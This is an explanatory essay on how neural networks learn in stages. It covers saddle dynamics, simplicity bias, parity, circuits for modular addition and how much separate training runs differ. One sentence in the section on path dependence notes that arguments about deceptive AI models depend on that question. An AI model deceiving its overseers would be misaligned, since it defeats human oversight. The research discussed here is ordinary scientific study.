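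A network without a hidden layer has only one weight w per feature, and w follows dw/dt = σ − w. The solution is w = σ(1 − e⁻ᵗ), so every feature is half learned at t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, whatever its strength. The table shows how much of each feature the two networks have learned.

| Time | Two layers, σ = 3 | Two layers, σ = 1 | One layer, any σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.04% | 50% |
| 1.7 | 47% | 0.3% | 82% |
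| 2.5 | 99% | 1.5% | 92% |
| 4.6 | 100% | 50% | 99% |

At t = 2.5, the two-layer network has almost finished learning one feature and has barely begun learning the other. Both networks can represent the same functions, so the two-layer network learns in stages because its two weights are multiplied together.

The equations assume orthogonal features and balanced weights, but Saxe and colleagues found that linear networks with small random starting weights followed the predicted curves closely. They saw similar behavior in a network with tanh neurons on the same task, but warn that this probably depends on the problem.

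Both networks in the table eventually reach the same function. The order of learning changes the final solution only if training stops early, or if the features learned first already fit the data and leave no error for the others to correct. The second case occurred in the squared-weights model in the previous section, where the weight with the larger effect grew first and ended up accounting for nearly all of the fit.

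The order also depends on the optimiser. In the simplified version of Muon that Dragutinović and colleagues analyse, a and b grow at the same constant rate for every feature. If that rate is 1 and the weights start near zero, then s = t², and a feature is complete at t = √σ. The feature of strength 1 finishes at t = 1 and the feature of strength 3 at t = 1.73, so the model learns the weaker feature first. Developers used Muon to train the language model DeepSeek-V4, so we can't assume that every current model learns its strongest features first.

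### From saddle to saddle

If a and b were both exactly zero, they would never change, because each weight grows in proportion to the other. But this point is not a minimum, since raising a and b together would lower the loss. It is a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. The two-layer network starts near one saddle and is near another once it has learned the feature of strength 3 but not the feature of strength 1. The loss is almost flat close to each saddle and drops quickly between them.

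*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) shows why larger networks contain sequences of saddles. A narrow network that has reached its best fit can be widened by adding a hidden neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. For common neurons without offsets, the wider network computes the same function and its gradient is still zero. The narrow network's best fit is therefore a resting point of the wider one, and usually a saddle, because the extra neuron could improve the fit.

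A wide network can also behave like a narrow one as it moves between saddles. Two neurons with identical weights get identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as a single neuron. When training leaves a saddle along such a path, the network gains only one or a few effective units at a time. Zhang and colleagues call a solution simple if it has few of these units, which means low rank in a linear network, few kinks in a ReLU network, few kernels in a convolutional network and few attention heads in an attention model.

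They found two reasons why some units grow before others. In linear networks, the data determine the order, as in the derivation above. In a simplified form of attention, the starting weights determine it, because growth is faster than exponential. The simplest example of such growth is dv/dt = v². If one unit starts at 0.02 and another at 0.01, then at t = 49 the first has reached 1, while the second has not quite doubled. A small random advantage decides which head learns first, though not necessarily what it learns. As the theory predicts, making all features equally strong removed the intermediate plateaus in linear networks but only shortened them in the attention model. Adding heads also shortened the plateaus in the attention model, while extra width made little difference to the linear network.

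Not every network learns in stages. A network with large random starting weights begins far from any effectively narrow one, so it generally doesn't pass close to the saddles. Networks with tanh neurons may begin with a simple solution and then leave the sequence, because two tanh neurons with proportional weights don't act as one. The analysis of the dynamics covers only certain two-layer networks, although simulations of several deeper ones showed the same pattern. For deep ReLU networks with small starting weights, *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves that along the best direction of escape from the first saddle, the largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other, a factor of 2 in the sixteenth layer.

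Zhang and colleagues suggest that networks with residual connections may also add whole layers in stages. They cite experiments in which large transformers lost almost no performance after researchers removed up to half of their deeper layers and trained them a little further. This is still a conjecture, but if it is right, the number of serial steps a network uses could begin low and grow only when more steps reduce the loss, which would be relevant to planning depth.

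### Evidence from transformers

Researchers worked out the stages of learning for products of matrices before they studied transformers in this way. With very small starting weights, gradient descent on such a product is equivalent to an algorithm called greedy low-rank learning. The algorithm fits the data as well as it can with a rank-one matrix, adds the direction that reduces the loss fastest, improves the fit again, and repeats until it can't reduce the loss any further. It never tests whether a different first direction would have led to a better rank-two matrix.

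*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for a simplified transformer. The weight matrices in its attention heads are diagonal, so the weights multiply in pairs like a and b above. If the starting weights have size α, each stage lasts for time proportional to log(1/α). The loss barely changes for most of the stage, and then at most one new pair of weights grows to full size. The next pair to grow is the one that reaches full size first, given its gradient at the current saddle and the size it has already reached.

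They then trained ordinary transformers, including image models and GPT-2 on encyclopedia text, using Adam and normal starting weights. Because the starting weights have high rank, the team measured the rank of the change since the start. This rank rose gradually and stayed low compared with the rank of the starting weights. In an image model, smaller starting weights made the effect stronger.

These measurements cover settings well outside the theorem, which excludes Adam, ReLU and the cross-entropy loss. They are weaker evidence about what the models compute, because a low-rank change to the weights can have a complicated effect on the output. Boix-Adserà and colleagues leave open which functions such a transformer tends to learn.

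*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reports that networks learn simple statistics of their training data before complex ones, and *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) extends the idea to transformers. In text, the simplest statistic is how often each word occurs, and the next simplest is which words tend to appear next to each other. A model that has learned only these can predict words much better than chance.

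A preference for simple features can persist to the end of training. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks trained on data where several features each predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling all the complex features at test time left the classification perfect, but scrambling only the simplest one reduced it to chance. The result held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. Many models that used the other features would also have fit the training data, but training found none of them. The order of learning matters most in this case, because the first feature learned leaves almost no error for the others to correct.

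### Parity, a rule without partial credit

Stagewise learning works when each stage lowers the loss. Parity is the standard example of a rule that can't be learned piece by piece. The input is a string of n bits, each written as 1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. A one-line program can compute the label, but the learner has to discover which k bits matter.

If the label is x₁x₂x₃, the guess x₁x₂ is right exactly when x₃ = 1, which is half the time. The guess x₁x₂x₄ is also right half the time, when x₃ and x₄ agree. For a parity of ten bits, a guess that includes nine of the right bits and one wrong one is still right only half the time. There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 bits out of 50, and about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 out of 100.

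Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that gradient descent can learn parity when k is small. They trained 15 kinds of network on parities of 2 to 4 bits out of 10 to 30, using fresh examples at every step. With a suitable learning rate, each kind solved every problem within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials, at every batch size they tried from 1 to 1,024. Three further kinds, including a simplified transformer, did so only with batches of at least 16. The error typically stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell suddenly.

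The networks were making progress during the plateau, not guessing at random. Random guessing sometimes succeeds early, but none of a million training runs did. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights and much less on which examples SGD drew. Barak and colleagues show that a network with partly adjusted weights gets a signal, unlike a guess that is itself a parity. The gradient is slightly larger for the relevant bits, so their weights grow steadily before the error improves.

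The signal weakens rapidly as k grows. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, estimate that with d input bits its size is about d^(−(k−1)/2) for relevant bits and d^(−(k+1)/2) for irrelevant ones. With 100 input bits, these are about 0.01 and 0.0001 for a 3-bit parity, and 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹ for a 10-bit parity. Detecting a signal of size ε against random noise takes about 1/ε² examples. For the relevant bits, this is d^(k−1), or 10,000 examples for the 3-bit parity and 10¹⁸ for the 10-bit one. "No signal" is therefore an exaggeration for small parities but accurate enough in practice for large ones.

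Parity is hard for gradient descent but not for every algorithm. If the labels contain no errors, each example gives one linear equation about which bits matter, and slightly more than n examples are usually enough to identify those bits.

Guess-and-check would be hopeless in practice for finding the sparse parities that gradient descent misses. Barak and colleagues point out that the chance of drawing a standard network that even correlates with a sparse parity shrinks exponentially with n. But guess-and-check might need far fewer examples. Ten hidden neurons are enough to represent a 10-bit parity, and with 100 inputs they have about 1,000 incoming weights. If each weight had to be right to five bits, networks that compute the parity would fill 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ of the volume. By the volume bound given earlier for guess-and-check, about 70,000 examples would then keep the error below 5% with 95% confidence,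 compared with some 10¹⁸ for SGD.

Nobody has measured this volume, and a very wide network would behave differently. In such a network, guess-and-check approaches the Gaussian process described earlier. The average prediction of that process comes from a kernel method, which needs on the order of dᵏ examples to learn such a parity. Parity clearly separates gradient descent from a draw over short programs, but whether it also separates gradient descent from guess-and-check depends on the size of the network.

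### Leap complexity

Abbe and colleagues propose a measure of how well a function can be learned piece by piece. They write the function as a sum of products of its input bits and consider every order of the products. For each order, they count the bits in each product that no earlier product contains, and take the maximum count. The leap complexity, or leap, is the smallest of these maximums.

| Function | New bits in each product, best order | Leap |
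|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ | 1, 2 | 2 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | 4 |

The function in the first row is a staircase. The network can detect z₁ directly, which makes the product z₁z₂ easier to detect, and so on. For the function in the last row, the network has to align with all four bits at once.

They conjecture that SGD needs a number of steps proportional to d^(Leap − 1), or to d if the leap is 1, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 input bits, this gives about 100 steps for the staircase and a million for the single product, up to constants. The conjecture assumes fresh random examples at each step, a fully connected network, and a target that depends on only a few of the inputs. They proved a version for two-layer networks trained with a modified SGD on a narrower class of functions of Gaussian inputs. The proof covers the sequence of stages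 only when the leaps grow during training.

In a simulation with 100 input bits, the target was the sum of four products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, each including all the bits of the one before. The test error fell in four stages with long plateaus between them. The network learned the products in order of length.

Adding a term to a function can make it easier for SGD to learn, even though the formula gets longer. A product of ten bits has a leap of 10 and needs on the order of d⁹ steps. Adding the product of the first five of those bits to the target lowers the leap to 5 and the number of steps to the order of d⁴. Ranking two functions by how easily SGD learns them can therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by program length.

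### Proposing programs instead of taking steps

In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) compared small steps with a search that proposes complete programs. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the candidate that makes the fewest errors on the data. They gave 100 labelled examples of an unknown rule to the language model GPT-5 and asked it for up to five Python programs. They then ran the programs on another 100 examples and kept the best. The model received no gradient updates and no feedback on its earlier attempts.

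For comparison, they trained transformers with 1 to 1.7 billion weights on the same 200 examples, either from scratch or starting from pretrained weights. The table shows percent accuracy on test inputs of length 100 and includes only the best transformer from each group. Guessing scores 50%.

| Rule | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned | Proposed programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 3 bits | 54.3 | 51.0 | 100 |
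| Parity of 10 bits | 51.3 | 50.7 | 100 |
| Is the string a palindrome? | 51.6 | 49.7 | 100 |
| Is the number prime? | 58.8 | 58.9 | 100 |
| Is the number plus 47 prime? | 56.0 | 60.3 | 80.6 |
| Parity of a SHA-256 hash | 51.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |

The programs were perfect on 10 of the 13 rules. The transformers often fit their training examples without finding the rule. More data didn't solve the problem. A smaller transformer trained on 100,000 examples of the 10-bit parity rule fit all of them but stayed near 50% accuracy on new ones.

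The networks that failed on 3-bit parity were trained on 200 fixed examples, where memorising is the easier way to lower the loss. Barak and colleagues' networks learned such rules, but their main experiments supplied fresh examples at every step, so the networks couldn't fit the data by memorising it. Barak and colleagues also saw networks on small datasets memorise first and generalise much later, so a longer run might have changed some of the results here.

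Singhal and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of examples that a low-precision form of SGD needs to learn parity. The bound is proportional to √N/2ᵇ, where N is the number of possible parities and b is the number of bits per gradient value. For parities of 10 out of 100 input bits, √N is about 4.2 million, so with 16-bit gradients the bound is about 63 examples, ignoring the constant factor. This is too low to explain why training failed with 100,000 examples.

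The two search methods didn't start with equal knowledge, because GPT-5 had already learned about parity and tests for prime numbers from its training data. In one recorded attempt, it tried rules about the last digit and the sum of the digits before settling on the Miller–Rabin test, a standard algorithm for recognising primes. It did no better than chance on the hash function, which is designed to make such guesses useless. Gradient descent also produced GPT-5, so small steps can lead to a system that finds these rules, even where they don't lead directly to a network that computes them.

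### Two small circuits against one large one

The essay *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* uses reachability to argue that SGD does not simply prefer the solution with the shortest description. Suppose two solutions fit the training data equally well. One consists of two circuits, each of which requires 10 correct binary choices and lowers the loss by itself. The other is a single circuit that requires 15 correct choices and has no effect until all of them are right.

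| Solution | Chance per random draw | Tries for stepwise search |
|---|---|---|
| Two 10-bit circuits | 2⁻²⁰, about 1 in a million | 2¹⁰ + 2¹⁰ = 2,048 |
| One 15-bit circuit | 2⁻¹⁵, about 1 in 33,000 | 2¹⁵ = 32,768 |

Random sampling finds the single large circuit 32 times as often as the pair of small ones. A stepwise search can keep the first small circuit while it looks for the second, so on average it finds the pair 16 times as fast as the large circuit. If each try tests one guess for the next small circuit and one for the large circuit, the search completes the pair first about 94% of the time.

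The two methods would disagree only if the indivisible circuit needed between 11 and 20 bits. In that range, stepwise search selects the pair, which random sampling would usually not select. Both methods would favour the indivisible circuit if it needed fewer bits than that, and the pair if it needed more.

The calculation depends most on the large circuit being indivisible. If its first 8 bits lowered the loss on their own, stepwise search would find it in about 2⁸ + 2⁷ = 384 tries, fewer than it needs for the pair. The calculation also assumes that training keeps the first small circuit and that the second still helps once the first is in place. The essay gives an example where the second circuit still helps. Each circuit recognises 90% of images with certainty and guesses among ten labels on the rest, and their hard cases are independent. One circuit alone has an average loss of 0.1 ×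 ln 10 = 0.23. Both together are uncertain on only 1% of images, which reduces the loss to 0.023.

Counting bits is also a simplification because gradient descent doesn't guess blindly within a circuit, as the hidden progress on parity shows. The essay acknowledges that ease of learning is not the same as the number of parameters to get right. There might also be many different pairs of small circuits that work, and with more than 32 equally good pairs, a random draw would favour a pair too. The essay's experiments on modular addition only partly fit the idea that circuits are learned separately, since they often formed two or three at a time.

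The essay predicts that trained networks will tend to use many shallow circuits working in parallel rather than one deep computation. This is close to a speed bias, a preference for solutions that need few serial steps. But it also notes that later circuits can use the outputs of earlier ones, so training could build a long sequential computation step by step if each step helps.

The effect on planning depth therefore depends on whether partial planning improves performance. In chess, looking one move ahead is better than not looking ahead, and looking two moves ahead is better still, so small improvements can build up a deeper search. In a maze whose corridors all look alike until the last step, a search that stops one step short does no better than chance. Training does miss solutions to some planning tasks like the maze. Gradient descent would return less planning than guess-and-check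 only if the planner were hard to build in useful parts and also filled more volume than the shallow alternatives.

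## What stepwise training leaves inside a network

If training builds a network from parts that each lowered the loss when they appeared, the finished network should contain more than one solution where a task allows several. It may also handle related cases with separate mechanisms, because merging them would not have lowered the loss. Researchers have looked for both patterns in small networks.

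### Two clues to one label

*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* reports a 2023 experiment in which each image combined a handwritten digit with a pattern, always from the same one of ten classes. A network could classify the images by recognising digits or by memorising patterns. The researchers made the two tasks about equally complex, so that each depended on roughly 100 directions in weight space. The network learned both, at similar rates.

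This seems to contradict the earlier finding that networks ignore all but the simplest of several perfectly predictive features. The results probably differ because the first feature leaves different amounts of error. A very simple feature quickly removes nearly all of it, but digits and patterns are both fairly hard, so a network that has partly learned one can still lower its loss by learning some of the other.

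The researchers then tested how redundant the two circuits were. Starting from the trained weights, they moved in a direction that disabled pattern recognition but preserved digit recognition. The digit circuit's loss barely changed. The whole network's loss stayed about ten times lower than the disabled circuit's but rose noticeably, although the researchers had expected to find a direction in which it would not rise at all. It probably rose because the two circuits fail on different images, as in the essay's example in the previous section.

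A simplified loss function shows why this matters for training. Let x and y measure how far each circuit is from working. If either circuit alone were enough, the loss could be x²y², which is zero whenever x or y is zero. Adding 0.1(x² + y²) means that each missing circuit increases the loss, even when the other circuit works.

| State of the circuits | x, y | Loss x²y² | Loss with the added term |
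|---|---|---|---|
| Neither works | 3, 3 | 81 | 82.8 |
| One works | 3, 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both work | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the first loss, gradient descent from (3, 2) ends at about (2.24, 0), where one circuit works and the other is unfinished. With the second loss, it moves from the same start towards the line y = 0 and then along it to (0, 0), where both circuits work. The essay calls such a path a sloped canyon, and the researchers found similar canyons in the real network. Each canyon was a minimum in every direction except the one leading down to the trained solution. Near that solution, the canyons merged into an ordinary bowl.

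A network can go on to learn a second solution after finding the first because the loss still slopes downward there. A circuit that corrected no remaining errors would get no gradient, so stepwise training should produce overlapping circuits more readily than fully redundant ones.

### Several frequencies for one sum

Modular addition gives a more detailed view, because researchers can read the algorithm from the weights. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of all possible pairs. They found that it worked as follows:

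1. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the circle's frequency.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two angles to get those of w(a + b).
3. It scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right.
4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies.

The main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. In exact arithmetic, any one of these would identify the right answer, but only by a tiny margin, with the right answer scoring 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6. So although the frequency circuits all do the same job, each one makes the answer more reliable.

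He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how a network comes to use many frequencies. They trained a two-layer network with 512 hidden neurons on addition modulo 23. Each neuron settled on a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies. For a simplified version of the network, they proved that the frequencies compete separately within each neuron. The frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights becomes dominant. Neurons with the same frequency end up with evenly spread phases, which cancels much of the noise in their individual outputs.

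This competition takes place in all the neurons at once, so several circuits can appear together. This is consistent with the 2023 essay's experiments, in which circuits appeared in pairs and triples. If circuits appeared independently at an average rate of one per 1,000 steps, the next would follow within 50 steps only about 5% of the time.

The pairs may arise because the frequencies start out nearly equal. When the input only marks which number is present, every frequency is equally strong in the data, so small differences in the starting weights decide the timing, and several circuits may finish forming at about the same time. By contrast, *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes a network that learned its frequencies in steps from inputs containing three waves with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. Alternatively, one circuit may make a particular second circuit necessary, as happens in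 a different algorithm for the same task.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the algorithm above the clock, because it adds angles as one adds hours. They found that similar networks often use another algorithm, which they call the pizza. It also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can compute the sum from the "slice" that contains the midpoint.

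The clock's score for a correct answer is the same whichever two numbers produced the sum. The pizza multiplies the score by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is smaller when the inputs are further apart on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, this factor is 0.97 for 1 and 2 but zero for 1 and 7. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre of the circle, although their sums differ.

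Several circles together can compensate for this weakness. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a network that added modulo 59, it got 32.8% of answers right. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%. They also found that each main circle had a partner with the angles doubled. Doubling brings numbers that are nearly opposite on the main circle close together, so the partner works best on the pairs that the main circle handles worst. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the partners form early in training to cover these errors, and that weight decay (a penalty on large weights) later makes them unimportant. This might explain some of the pairs of circles in the essay's experiments, since once the first circle has formed, its remaining errors favour one particular partner.

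The algorithm a network learns depends on what its architecture makes easy. The clock algorithm has to multiply signals, which attention can do, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute. As Zhong and colleagues increased the strength of attention, one-layer transformers switched from the pizza to the clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. All the networks in this comparison had perfect accuracy on held-out pairs, so that measure could not have distinguished the two algorithms.

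How different the two algorithms are depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by combining several pieces of partial information about it. Many networks use neither algorithm in a recognisable form. Among the transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained successfully, only 34% of those with one layer had circular representations, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers.

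### One skull, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that each draw a single picture. The network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel shows everything it can do. Each hidden neuron also produces a picture, and these pictures show how the network builds the final image.

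The comparison networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations. Visitors saw 15 images at a time and chose the ones they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm altered and recombined the networks that generated them. Kumar and colleagues took the networks for a skull, a butterfly and an apple from the site. They converted each one into an equivalent network with ordinary layers, then trained a second network with the same architecture from random weights, using gradient descent, to reproduce the picture.

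The trained network's skull looked the same as the evolved network's, but the neurons that produced it looked different. Left-right symmetry appeared in the evolved network's early layers and persisted through later ones, while none of the trained network's 12 layers before the output showed it. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that separate parts handle what could be a single concept, such as the two sides of a face. "Entangled" means that changing one feature also changes unrelated ones.

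Kumar and colleagues tested this by changing one weight at a time and redrawing the picture. In the evolved skull, some weights controlled recognisable features, such as the height of the mouth, and most changes preserved the symmetry. In the trained skull, changing a weight produced meaningless distortions. The trained network might have been equally well organised across combinations of neurons rather than in single ones, so they also changed weights in random combinations. The difference remained. Networks with only ReLU neurons were fractured too.

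The evidence is still limited to three pictures and very small networks, and the researchers mostly judged the results by eye. They chose which weight changes to show in the paper, though they published the full set. The main limitation is that the evolved networks are not a random sample of networks that draw a skull. People tend to like symmetry, and Picbreeder's users found it between the 20th and 36th iterations of the skull's ancestry, long before the picture looked like a skull.

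Picbreeder also worked in steps. Each ancestor had to appeal to someone but didn't have to resemble the final picture. Small steps alone therefore don't explain the fracturing, and what each step is rewarded for may matter more. An earlier experiment that Kumar and colleagues cite supports this. When the same evolutionary algorithm worked towards fixed Picbreeder images without human choices, it produced networks with many more neurons and connections than the originals.

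Later work shows that gradient descent can find more orderly solutions if training favours them. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to compress the activity of the first and adds the reconstruction error to the first network's loss, which penalises irregular internal patterns. A network trained this way to draw the butterfly had visibly more regular neurons and produced almost the same picture. The fastest version of the method also cut the median number of steps a transformer needed to generalise on division modulo 97 from 98,000 to 8,000.

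Architecture also matters. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of evolved networks and retrained the other weights from random values, and some of the symmetry returned. They also trained dense networks and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others, which left more organised circuits. Three standard pruning methods did not produce this improvement. For each picture, organisation peaked at one depth and declined in shallower and deeper networks.

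Do and colleagues also address whether random sampling would find such organised solutions. For a task with P reusable parts and a network with L layers of width W, they derive an upper limit on the share of low-loss weight settings that have suitably sparse wiring:

W! / [(W − P)! × W^(P(L−1))]

With four parts and four layers, the limit is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ at a width of 20 and 10⁻¹⁶ at a width of 100. The definition requires missing connections to have weights of exactly zero, which a continuous random draw never produces, so the formula is better read as a count of wiring patterns than as an estimate of volume. Still, it suggests that guess-and-check would seldom return a tidy network either. The skull experiment shows that gradient descent missed a tidy solution, but not that a random model that fits the data would be any tidier.

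### Stages in transformers

A finished network does not show the order in which its parts formed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, identifies grokking as the setting where researchers have most completely tracked how a circuit forms. Grokking occurs when a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later.

In two studies of transformers, as with parity, a sudden change in behaviour followed a gradual change in the weights. Nanda and colleagues measured their modular-addition transformer's loss throughout training with all but the five key frequencies removed. This loss fell steadily while accuracy on new pairs was still low. That accuracy then rose sharply as weight decay removed the parts of the network that had memorised the training data. Sheppard and colleagues saw something similar in 2026. One of their transformers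 fit its training data within 1,000 steps and generalised only after about 79,000, but blurred versions of its final internal patterns were visible well before it generalised.

Language models also contain circuits whose parts depend on one another. A standard example is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has appeared before. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, the circuit predicts "Lovelace". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) illustrates it in a two-layer transformer. An attention head in the first layer attaches to each word a record of the word before it. A head in the second layer then finds a place where that record matches the current word and copies the word there.

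The second head cannot do this without the first. If neither head were useful alone, the circuit would resemble the indivisible ones that small steps tend to miss. But the first head can probably help by itself, since the last two words predict the next one better than the last word alone does. It could form for that reason and later become part of the induction circuit. Induction heads typically appear during a short period early in training, after the model has learned simpler statistics.

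Evidence is mixed on how unified the circuits of large models are. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis in which Claude added 36 and 59 partly by estimating the sum. They also found that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but gave a wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it used separate methods for different objects. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, but this doesn't prove that it used a single method. Sheppard and colleagues, by contrast, point to studies that found orderly geometric representations of counting, colours and days of the week in language models. They suggest that models may represent well-covered topics in a more unified way than rare ones.

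### Parallel parts and serial depth

The 2023 essay's prediction of many parallel circuits has better support than its prediction of little deep computation. The digit and pattern circuits worked in parallel, as did the frequencies in modular addition. But these tasks don't need a long series of steps, and a one-layer transformer can perform only a few steps in sequence. These results are therefore weak evidence of what a deep network would do on a task where serial computation helps.

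There is also direct evidence that networks build complex parts from simpler ones. *Deep learning as program synthesis* describes an image classifier in which a neuron that responds to dog heads takes its input from detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The same edge detectors help recognize wheels, faces and buildings. Ordinary gradient-based training produced this serial computation with shared parts, which is close to the opposite of a fractured one.

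It also supports the essay's caveat that later circuits can build on earlier ones. The staircase functions in the previous section are an idealised chain of this kind, and the induction head is a short one in real networks.

A bias towards shallow computation would therefore have to come from tasks like the maze described earlier, where partial solutions don't help. Even for those tasks, trained networks need to be compared with other networks that fit the data, and none of the circuit studies above examined networks found by random sampling. In the earlier modular-arithmetic comparison, which did include such networks, the sampled networks spread information over more independent directions than the trained ones. This is only an indirect measure of organisation, but the result doesn't support the idea that gradient descent produces more scattered solutions than random sampling.

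## Whether different training runs reach the same solution

In the modular-addition networks described above, random differences in the starting weights determined which frequencies each network used, but the networks still computed the same sums. If such differences also change what a model does on new inputs, the result of training is much harder to predict.

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. If path dependence is low, static properties of the finished solutions, such as volume or simplicity, are enough to predict which one training returns. If it is high, one has to follow the order of learning, because features learned early can crowd out others. Some arguments about deceptive models depend on which is the case. Hebbar and Hubinger remain mostly agnostic,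 but they say what to expect at each extreme:

| | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Early circuits vary between runs and shape the outcome | Outcomes are highly consistent |
| Late training | Broad properties of the model stay roughly constant | Broad properties often change drastically |
| Early circuits | They survive to the end | Better circuits often replace them |
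| Predicting the result | Requires reasoning through the stages | A fixed preference, such as one for small circuits, may be enough |

They suspect that these properties go together but leave the question open.

Variation between runs does not by itself show path dependence. Guess-and-check, which samples parameters at random until some fit the training data, also returns different functions from run to run, though each guess is independent of the earlier ones. Its probability of returning a function is proportional to that function's volume in parameter space. To rule out volume as the explanation, an experiment would have to show that gradient descent finds functions at frequencies out of proportion to their volumes, or that the result depends on something guess-and-check ignores, such as the order of the training examples.

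### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned (further trained) the pretrained language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. All runs used the same data and pretrained weights, and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small output classifier.

On new examples of the same kind, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs for which common shortcuts give the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks for shared words will answer that it does. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs like this, from 4% to 76% on a similar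 type with an added prepositional phrase, and from 5% to 55% over the whole category of misleading word overlap.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima that training is equally likely to reach. Their average results indicate that the chances are not quite equal. Mean accuracy on the swapped sentences was 19%, compared with 50% for guessing, so most models tended to use the shortcut. On misleading passive sentences, no model scored above 4%.

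Some differences in test scores between runs are only noise from a finite test set. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), 1,000 fine-tuned copies of the smaller BERT model had test scores with a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation of their true accuracy was only 0.21 points. For the larger BERT model, that estimate was 2.08 points, so its runs differed in true accuracy. Noise of the size seen in the smaller model's scores can't explain a range from 0% to 66% on HANS.

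Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, took pairs of McCoy's models with weights θ₁ and θ₂ and measured the loss along the straight line between them in weight space, αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂. The loss stayed low between two models that relied on word overlap and between two that handled syntax better, but it rose to a barrier between one of each kind. The barriers appeared in the loss on ordinary examples, even though the strategies differed most clearly on HANS.

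A barrier alone doesn't prove that two models compute different functions. If a model multiplies its input by ab, the settings (a, b) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function, but their midpoint (0, 0) always outputs zero. But here the groups did behave differently, and group membership predicted HANS performance much better than sharpness did. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes grouping the models by HANS score and grouping them by barriers as essentially equivalent. Models near the boundary between groups behave somewhat like those on the other side.

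Juneja and colleagues followed the groups during training on a related task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Some shortcut models near the boundary moved towards the better group, but models near the centre of either group settled more firmly there. For those central models, a check midway through training would have predicted the final strategy, as expected if path dependence is high.

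### When runs split

The training data help determine whether runs disagree. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. The training examples fit both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and a rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule produces a question that begins with "Doesn't", while the second produces the correct question, which begins with "Does".

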